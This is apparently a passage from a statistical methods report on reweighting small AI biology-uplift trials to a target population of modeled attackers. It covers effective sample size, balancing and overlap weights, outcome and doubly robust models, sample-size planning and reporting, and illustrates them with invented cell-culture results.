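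One-step weights raised the effective sample size by an average of 43% in the randomized setting and 87% in the observational one, compared with conventional weights from logistic regressions. The gain was larger in the observational setting because the conventional weights multiplied estimates from two models. In some runs, one person had nearly all of the conventional weight. One-step weights also reduced the root-mean-square error by an average of 86% in the randomized setting and 70% in the observational one.

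The gain in ESS explains only a small part of the gain in accuracy. A 43% higher ESS would reduce the standard error by about 16%. Most of the rest probably comes from better covariate balance, which matters greatly here because the hidden covariates explain about 98% of the variation in outcomes. Covariates in an uplift trial usually predict much less. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, each additional standard deviation of prior biology experience multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by only 1.02, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.43.

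The logistic weights were also a weak baseline. When the effect was zero for everyone and the study was randomized, an unweighted comparison would have been unbiased, with a standard error of about 3. The logistic weights had errors of 17.5 and 19.0 when they used the observed covariates, and one-step weights had errors of 2.9 and 2.3. One-step weighting avoided most of the error that the logistic weights added, but was only slightly more accurate than not weighting.

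### When no exact solution exists

In the running example, one-step weighting cannot improve on the original weights if it must match the target exactly. With education as the only covariate, the least variable weights that give degree-holders 60% of the internet arm's total weight are the weights of 6.17 and 0.44 from the first section. Exact balancing can reduce variability only when several sets of weights produce the target averages.

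In a small arm, it may be impossible to match the target's averages with nonnegative weights. If the target's average age is 35 and everyone in the arm is younger than 35, no such weights exist. If the arm includes one older person, a match may be possible, but only with extreme weights. For example, if that person is 36 and nobody else is over 30, they must get at least 83% of the weight to bring the average to 35.

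With several covariates, there may be no weights that match all the target averages, even when each average is within the recruits' range. Suppose the target averages are one standard deviation above the recruits' on each of three independent, normally distributed covariates. An exact match requires at least one recruit who is at least as far along the combined direction of those shifts as the target average. An arm of 20 has no such recruit 43% of the time, and an arm of 75 has none 4% of the time, so exact matching fails at least that often.

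Matching many covariates can fail even when the target has the same averages as the population that supplied the recruits, because a small sample spread over many dimensions often doesn't surround those averages. With ten independent, symmetrically distributed covariates, an arm of 20 has no exact solution half of the time, and an arm of 30 has none about 3% of the time.

Failure to find a solution is at least easy to notice. A logistic participation model would usually still produce weights, and the analyst would have to check the averages to discover that they don't match. When there is no solution, the analyst can match fewer functions, widen the tolerances, or choose a target that the trial can represent. Allowing negative weights also often restores a solution, but it relies on extrapolation, as regression does.

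### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance controls the trade-off between bias and variance. In the running example, a tolerance of 10 percentage points lets the weighted share of degree-holders fall from 60% to 50%. The solver uses all 10 points because any move toward the arm's own mix makes the weights less variable. The standard errors in the next table again assume an outcome variance of 0.25.

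| Tolerance | ESS, internet arm | ESS, AI arm | Standard error | Bias if uplifts differ by 20 points | Bias if they differ by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 37.4 | 14.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 25.3 | 47.8 | 12.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 points | 35.2 | 59.6 | 10.6 | 4 | 10 |

Here the tolerance has the same effect as capping both arms at a common share of degree-holders. The tolerance is easier to justify than a cap because the analyst sets it in terms of a covariate rather than a weight. It also extends to several covariates, where it is hard to foresee how a cap on the weights would affect each average. With general functions Bₖ, multiply each function's tolerance by the absolute value of its coefficient in the outcome; the bias in each arm is at most the sum of these products.

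Kang and Schafer's rule of thumb is that intervals and tests begin to deteriorate when the bias exceeds about 40% of the standard error. If the uplifts of degree-holders and others differ by 50 points, a 10-point tolerance brings the bias to that limit. A 20-point tolerance gives a bias of 94% of the standard error, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true uplift about 84% of the time.

A strict tolerance raises the ESS only slightly. In an application to a health-screening experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues allowed imbalances of up to 0.05 of each covariate's standard deviation in the target. For the share of degree-holders, the same tolerance is about 2.4 percentage points, which would raise the internet arm's ESS only from 18.6 to about 20. The analyst should also compare the two arms with each other, because if the target's average lies between theirs, one arm can end up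 below it and the other above it, each within its tolerance.

### Overlap weights

Overlap weights reduce variability by changing the population that the estimate describes. In an observational study, a person whose probability of treatment is e gets a weight of 1 − e if treated and e if untreated. No weight can exceed 1, and the weighted sample emphasizes people who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. In a trial that assigns people with even odds, e is one half for everyone, so everyone gets the same weight and the estimate doesn't change.

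The same idea can apply to trial participation. Multiplying the inverse-odds weight, (1 − p)/p, by the participation probability p gives a weight of 1 − p, which stays below 1 however small p is. The estimate then describes people who are common in both the trial and the target, and each profile's share is proportional to p(1 − p) times its share of the combined data.

Matsouaka and Zhou recommend overlap weights, and two similar methods, for observational studies in which some people were very unlikely to receive one of the treatments. They argue that methods that force covariates to balance can still be unstable when these low probabilities reflect how doctors choose treatments. In medical terms, the overlap population consists of patients for whom doctors are uncertain which treatment is better.

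That justification doesn't apply to attackers. The trial has the best evidence about people who resemble both the volunteers and the modeled attackers, but these people aren't necessarily the most likely or most dangerous attackers. As with the 0.1 cutoff for trimming, the result also depends on how many target members the analyst adds to the data. The next table combines all 146 participants in the running example with different numbers of target members.

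| Imaginary target members added | Degree-holders in the overlap population |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 146 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 18% |

Adding as many target members as there are participants is a reasonable convention. If the analyst then weights each arm to 31% degree-holders, the ESS is 48 in the internet arm and 69 in the AI arm, and the standard error falls from 14.2 to 9.4 points. Capping degree-holders at 32% of each arm gives similar figures.

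Overlap weights are useful for testing whether AI access helps anyone who resembles the attackers at all. They have the same disadvantage as capping for estimating uplift among the attackers as a whole, and they make the choice of population less visible.

### Outcome models

An analyst can avoid participation weights by fitting a regression in each arm that predicts the outcome from the covariates. The analyst then uses both regressions to predict outcomes for everyone in the target population, averages the predictions for each arm, and takes the difference between the two averages.

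No single participant appears to have a large weight in this procedure, but every linear regression implies weights. Suppose the only covariate is age, and let xᵢ be a person's age in standard deviations from the arm's average. If the target's average is d on the same scale, the prediction for the target is Σ wᵢYᵢ, with

wᵢ = (1 + dxᵢ)/n.

The sum of the squared weights is (1 + d²)/n, so the effective sample size is n/(1 + d²). These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any balancing weights, including negative ones, that match average age exactly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show more generally that certain settings of their method give the same estimate as linear regression.

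If an arm of 40 people has an average age of 24 with a standard deviation of 4, and the target has an average age of 32, the shift is 2 standard deviations and regression has an ESS of 8. Weighting by the true ratio of the age distributions would have a large-sample ESS of less than 1. Regression gets its higher ESS by giving a 32-year-old 12.5% of the weight and a 20-year-old −2.5%. A success by the 20-year-old therefore lowers the predicted success rate among attackers, because it makes the fitted line flatter.

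This extrapolation is accurate if the true relationship is linear, but can be badly wrong if it isn't. If the true success rate includes a curved term of c × x² percentage points, the straight-line prediction for a target with the same spread of ages is wrong by c × d² points. With c = 3 and d = 2, the error is 12 points. In an arm of 40, the standard error of the estimate of c is about 5.6 points, so the curve would usually go undetected. The regression's standard error doesn't include this risk because it is calculated as if there were no curve.

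For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but it still assumes a shape for the relationship between covariates and outcome beyond the range of the data. It also needs enough successes. With so few people completing the core sequence, a model with several covariates would mostly fit chance patterns.

In the running example, a regression is no more precise than weighting unless it adds an assumption. If it estimates a separate success rate for each education group in each arm, its prediction for the target is 60% of the degree-holders' rate plus 40% of everyone else's. This is the weighted estimate, with the same standard error of 14.2 points.

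If the model instead assumes that uplift is the same for both education groups, the standard error falls to 8.4 points. But this assumption rules out the difference that was the reason for reweighting, and the estimate gives degree-holders' uplift only 13% of the weight, whatever their share of the target. Partial pooling, which Hong and colleagues used across tasks, is a possible compromise across profiles. It pulls each profile's estimated uplift toward the average, most strongly for profiles with few participants.

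An outcome model can greatly reduce variance when it is correct. In the 200-person trials simulated by Dahabreh and colleagues, the outcome model's estimate had a variance of 0.076, compared with 1.13 for normalized weights, and neither had much bias. The outcome model's variance was also slightly below that of the unweighted estimate. However, the simulated outcomes followed the fitted linear model exactly, and the covariates explained at least three-quarters of their variation in the full cohort. A real uplift trial is unlikely to meet either condition.

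### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator uses both an outcome model and weights. For one arm, with normalized weights vᵢ, a common version is

average of m(X) over the target + Σ vᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)),

where m(X) is the outcome model's prediction. The second term is a weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. If the outcome model is correct, those errors average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, they estimate how far the model's predictions are off in the target and correct for it. In a large sample, the estimate is therefore close to the truth if either model is right.

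Large weights can still make the correction unreliable. Suppose one person has 30% of an arm's weight and a predicted success rate of 50%. Their result then moves the arm's estimate by 15 points, up if they succeed and down if they fail. If the average prediction for the target is 90% and everyone else's errors cancel, a success by this person raises the estimated success rate to 105%, which is impossible.

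In the same 200-person simulations by Dahabreh and colleagues, doubly robust estimates had a variance of 0.15 with normalized weights and 0.26 without normalization. The variance of 0.15 is far below that of weighting alone but about twice that of the outcome model. Dahabreh and colleagues caution that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary greatly, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one from the same model without weights.

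Kang and Schafer examined this problem by making both models moderately wrong. In their simulation, they estimated the average outcome in a population when about half of the outcomes were missing. The true average was 210, but people with observed outcomes averaged 200. They fitted a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for whether it was observed, both using distorted versions of the covariates. Both models looked acceptable. In one sample of 200 people, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation and its errors showed no obvious pattern. Each model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

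Kang and Schafer tested the methods on 1,000 samples of 200 people and another 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. Weighting with the wrong logistic model gave biased and very imprecise estimates. Many doubly robust methods did better than simple weighting, but none that they tried was more accurate than the regression alone, even though the regression was also wrong. They conclude that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

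The result prompted several published replies. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe the dispute as part of a longer-running division between statisticians who favor likelihood models and those who favor weighting. James Robins and colleagues commented on how doubly robust estimators perform when the weights are highly variable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite that comment for the idea of sample-bounded estimators, whose estimates must stay within the range of the observed outcomes. Nonnegative weights that sum to one guarantee this, and so does averaging predictions from a logistic model fitted with the weights.

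Such bounds would prevent the 105% success rate above, but they would not make the estimate accurate, because a rate between 0% and 100% can still depend almost entirely on one person. Kang and Schafer's results also don't show that regression is generally safer. Their regression model was wrong but still predicted outcomes well, and the observed group's average was only a quarter of a standard deviation from the population's. A regression could have much larger errors in an uplift trial with weak predictors and a target population that differs greatly from the participants.

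### What each remedy gives up

For an uplift trial with about 75 people per arm, the most defensible choice is to match the target on one or two covariates, using the least variable nonnegative weights that meet a tolerance fixed before the analyst sees the outcomes. These weights show which participants the estimate depends on, and they don't extrapolate beyond the data. A regression is a useful comparison. If its estimate is very different from the weighted one, the analyst should find out which part of the target the regression extrapolated to. A doubly robust estimate adds little when both of its models depend on the same few people.

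| Remedy | Main assumption | Estimand | Weakness in a small trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer covariates | The omitted covariates don't modify uplift, or have the same distribution in the trial and target | Uplift in the target, if the assumption holds | Subgroup tests are too weak to identify the modifiers |
| Balancing weights, exact match | Expected outcomes are linear in the matched functions | Uplift in the target | There may be no solution, or one person may have most of the weight |
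| Balancing weights, with tolerance | As above, and the remaining imbalance matters little | Uplift in the target, with some bias | The data can't show how large the bias is |
| Overlap weights | People who resemble both groups are of interest | Uplift in the population of overlap | The population may be far from the target and depends on the relative sizes of the two samples |
| Outcome model | The fitted relationship holds throughout the target | Uplift in the target | It extrapolates from few people, and the standard error leaves out errors in the model's shape |
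| Doubly robust estimator | Either the outcome model or the weights are correct | Uplift in the target | Both models may be wrong, and large weights magnify individual errors |

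## Deciding whether a trial can support reweighting

If researchers know roughly how the volunteers will differ from the target population, they can judge before recruiting anyone whether a trial will support reweighting. Once they have the covariates and arm assignments, they can check again without looking at who succeeded.

### Planning the sample size

The design effect converts a desired effective sample size (ESS) into a number of participants:

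participants needed = desired ESS × design effect.

With about 75 people per arm, Hong and colleagues expected a 90% chance of detecting their assumed increase in core-sequence completion. Keeping an effective sample size of 75 in each arm after reweighting to the running example's target would take about 291 people in the internet arm and 148 in the AI arm, or 439 in total, about three times the number in the example. The example's effective sample sizes, 18.6 in the internet arm and 37.4 in the AI arm, would reduce the chance of detecting that increase from 90% to about 50%.

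The internet arm needs more people only because it happened to get few degree-holders. A planner can't predict that imbalance, so they would use the share expected among recruits. If 15% have degrees, the design effect is 2.6 and each arm needs 194 people, or 388 in total. Stratified randomization, which assigns degree-holders separately from everyone else, would keep both arms close to this share. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises trials with fewer than 500 people to measure participants' expertise and familiarity with AI, then randomize in blocks within strata. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to ensure enough laboratory space.

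Stratification doesn't control how many degree-holders enroll. Among 388 recruits, researchers would expect 58 degree-holders, but about one trial in 20 would enroll 46 or fewer, which would leave each arm with an ESS of about 60 or less. Quotas for degree-holders would remove this risk and could avoid the large weights.

As the difference from the target grows, the required sample size quickly becomes impractical. For a normally distributed covariate, an ESS of 75 requires 204 people per arm if the shift is one standard deviation, and 712 if it is 1.5. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. In a trial of 110 people with two equal arms, a shift of one standard deviation leaves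 an ESS of about 20 per arm.

### When success is rarer than expected

An ESS of 75 would still have been too small for the primary outcome, because only 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence. The next table gives the ESS needed for a 90% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, using the normal approximation. The forecast comes from a survey that accompanied the trial, which polled subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction).

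| Completion rates, internet arm and AI arm | ESS per arm | Participants per arm at a design effect of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (planning assumption) | 75 | 194 |
| 12.0% and 27.0% (forecast) | 118 | 305 |
| 6.6% and 17.4% (actual internet rate, odds tripled) | 152 | 393 |
| 6.6% and 12.3% (actual internet rate, odds doubled) | 440 | 1,140 |

The planning assumption implies that AI access roughly triples the odds of completion. Detecting the same relative effect at the actual internet rate takes twice the ESS. Hong and colleagues calculate that, without reweighting, their trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds and 36% power to detect a doubling. They suggest larger pilot studies to get realistic success rates, which would also help with planning for reweighting.

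*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes two recommendations that would raise the required sample sizes further. It recommends requiring a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which in a two-sided test raises the first row of the table to an ESS of 147 and 380 participants per arm. It also recommends allowing about four times the usual sample size when testing whether an effect differs between groups. That factor assumes that the groups are equally large and that the difference in effect is as large as the average effect. If only 15% of participants have degrees, the factor for testing whether education modifies uplift is nearly eight.

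### An index of similarity

Trials in education face a similar problem, because the schools that volunteer often differ from the schools that policymakers care about. In *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?* (2014), the statistician Elizabeth Tipton proposed an index of how closely a trial resembles its target. The analyst fits a model for the probability of being in the trial and divides the fitted values into bins. If p_T is a bin's share of the target and p_R its share of the trial, the index is

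Σ √(p_T × p_R),

with the sum over all bins. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Tipton calls generalizability very high at 0.90 or above, high from 0.80 to 0.90, medium from 0.50 to 0.80, and low below 0.50.

In the running example, each education group is one bin. The index is √(0.60 × 0.097) + √(0.40 × 0.903), or 0.84, in the internet arm and 0.91 in the AI arm. Generalizability is therefore "high" in the internet arm and "very high" in the AI arm, even though weighting cuts their effective sample sizes by three-quarters and by half, respectively.

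When a normally distributed covariate shifts by d standard deviations, the index is exp(−d²/8) and the usable fraction of a large sample is exp(−d²), which is the index raised to the eighth power.

| Index | Usable fraction | ESS in an arm of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66% | 50 |
| 0.90 | 43% | 32 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 13 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | less than 1 |

An index of 0.80 may be adequate for a trial with thousands of participants, but in an arm of 75 it leaves an effective sample size of 13. Tipton's labels describe how similar the two populations are, so they can't replace a calculation of precision.

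It is also hard to judge whether a small sample resembles the population. Tipton, Hallberg, Hedges and Chan studied samples of 10 to 70 sites in *Implications of Small Samples for Generalization* (2017). They found that even random samples often differ substantially from the population by chance, and that rules of thumb from observational research are much too strict at these sizes. One common rule is that the sample and population averages of each covariate should differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. With ten independent covariates, a random sample of 40 people would break that rule on at least one covariate about 70% of the time.

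A fairer test compares the trial with random samples of the same size from the target. A random sample of 72 people from the running example's target would usually contain 49% to 71% degree-holders. The internet arm's 9.7% is far outside that range, so chance alone can't explain the difference. But Tipton and colleagues conclude that sharp inferences from small experiments to large populations are difficult even with random sampling, so an arm that passes this test may still be too small.

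### Low effective sample sizes in drug appraisals

Health technology assessment, which helps public health systems decide whether to pay for treatments, has long experience with reweighted trials. Remiro-Azócar describes poor overlap and small effective sample sizes (ESS) as widespread in these assessments, and calls ESS a convenient one-number diagnostic of overlap.

In 2016, David Phillippo and colleagues wrote technical guidance on such comparisons for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the health service in England. They asked companies to report the distribution of the weights and the ESS, but didn't set a minimum ESS. Phillippo and colleagues later reviewed 268 NICE appraisals published between 2010 and April 2018, 18 of which used population adjustment. NICE's committees treated the adjusted results with caution and typically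 looked for greater cost-effectiveness to reduce the risk of a wrong decision.

Remiro-Azócar's simulations suggest why a fixed minimum ESS would be hard to defend. In the hardest setting, where the ESS was about 21 per arm, the reweighted estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.77, but its bias was only −0.04. Capping the weights at the 95th percentile reduced the standard error to 0.56 and increased the bias to 0.16. An analyst whose estimate falls below a required ESS can always cap the weights until it passes, but this narrows the confidence interval while adding bias that the interval doesn't reflect. In these simulations, though, the analyst knew which covariates modified the effect.

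The best evidence for a minimum ESS comes from simulations by Cheng and colleagues, in which intervals became unreliable when the ESS was no larger than the number of covariates. This minimum rises with each covariate the analyst adds, and an ESS above it can still give an interval too wide to be useful.

### Judging the interval against the decision

How much precision a trial needs depends on the decision it informs. With equal effective sample sizes in the two arms, a 95% margin of m on the uplift requires

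ESS per arm = 2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the success rate. If p is 50%, the most demanding case, a margin of ±20 percentage points takes an ESS of 48 per arm and a margin of ±10 points takes 192. At a design effect of 2.6, these correspond to 124 and 497 participants per arm. A single minimum such as 50 would be enough for one of these margins and far too low for the other.

In the invented cell-culture results from earlier sections, the transported uplift is 11.4 points. Recomputing the weights for each omission gives a margin of ±31, so the interval runs from about −19 to 42. Suppose a developer would add safeguards only if uplift in the target were 50 points or more. The interval excludes uplift that large, so the trial is informative despite an ESS of 18.6 in the internet arm. If the threshold were 10 points, the estimate would be little help, because the interval includes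 values well above and well below 10.

That conclusion also has to hold for other plausible versions of the target. If 90% of the modeled attackers had degrees, the interval would run from about −35 to 55, and the developer could no longer rule out an uplift of 50 points. The decision would then depend on an assumption about how many attackers have degrees, which the trial can't test.

This approach works only if the developer chooses the threshold in advance, since someone who has seen the interval can pick a threshold just outside it. For benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks AI developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they set those thresholds. The same requirement would suit uplift trials.

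A fixed minimum effective sample size is simpler and leaves less room for argument, so it may be useful as a warning that a confidence interval needs closer inspection. But a trustworthy interval is a better guide to whether to report an estimate. Before relying on the interval, the analyst should check that the most heavily weighted group includes both successes and failures, and that few bootstrap samples fail to produce an estimate.

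### What current guidance asks for

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their 28 criteria for benchmarks and cover uplift trials in a preliminary appendix, which is based partly on interviews with people who have run such trials. They point out that researchers can't recruit terrorists and must make assumptions about which characteristics of terrorists matter. The appendix recommends reporting how participants were recruited and their age, education and previous experience, and stating clearly what the trial has the power to show. An outsider would need this information to attempt a reweighting, but the appendix doesn't mention weights or ESS.

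Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners see recruitment as a central limit on generalizing from uplift trials. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed aimed, at least in part, to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. The main text mentions reweighting as a way to correct for imbalance or attrition within the trial, but does not mention effective sample size. The precision lost to reweighting falls under statistical conclusion validity, the standard category that covers power and precision. The main text leaves out this category because the practitioners' concerns were mostly about defining, identifying and generalizing effects. RAND also released the study, as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a working-paper series whose papers may not have had formal peer review.

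The most relevant guidance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommends that researchers define the target population separately from the sample, report how the two compare overall and in each arm, and check whether influential observations change the results. An appendix adds that applying a result to a new setting "requires replication or transport analyses". But the guidelines don't explain how to do a transport analysis or when one is too imprecise to use, and they don't mention participant weights or effective sample size. They also haven't yet had a systematic community review or a pilot test.

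The guidelines recommend collecting baseline data before randomization. Hong and colleagues gave their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had started work in their assigned arms. A few days in a laboratory could change how people rate their biology experience or familiarity with AI, though not their education. If AI access affects those answers, weights based on them could bias the comparison between the arms.

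Hong and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to predict that, for new participants and tasks, AI access would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is not a transported estimate, because the model relies on the variation among the trial's volunteers and tasks without adjusting the participant mix to match a population with different education or experience. The researchers caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

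### What a report should show

Readers need enough information to see how much the estimate depends on a few people and on the analyst's choices. The next table shows one way to report this for the running example, using the invented cell-culture results. The 95% margins are based on leaving out each participant in turn and recomputing the weights.

| Item | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 people with 8.6% each, 65 with 0.6% | 15 people with 4.0% each, 59 with 0.7% |
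| ESS | 18.6 out of 72 | 37.4 out of 74 |
| Largest share for one person | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Combined share of the five largest weights | 43% | 20% |
| Degree-holders before and after weighting (target 60%) | 9.7% and 60% | 20.3% and 60% |

| Estimate | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 13.4 ± 16 |
| Weighted, no cap | 11.4 ± 31 |
| Capped, with degree-holders at 51% of each arm | 11.8 ± 27 |
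| Capped, with degree-holders at 32% of each arm | 12.6 ± 20 |
| Weighted, range when leaving out one person | 5.6 to 15.6 |

The report should include the results for every cap in the analysis plan. Here they differ from the uncapped estimate by little more than a point. The range of estimates from leaving out one person at a time shows only how much the estimate depends on each individual, so it is much narrower than the confidence interval and can't replace it.

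The report should also show the balance on characteristics that the weights did not use, such as age or biology experience.

Publishing the eight counts of successes and failures by arm and education level would let readers reproduce most of these figures and try a different target population, without revealing anything about laboratory methods. With more covariates, some groups would contain only one or two people, and researchers might have to combine groups or restrict access to the data to protect participants' privacy.
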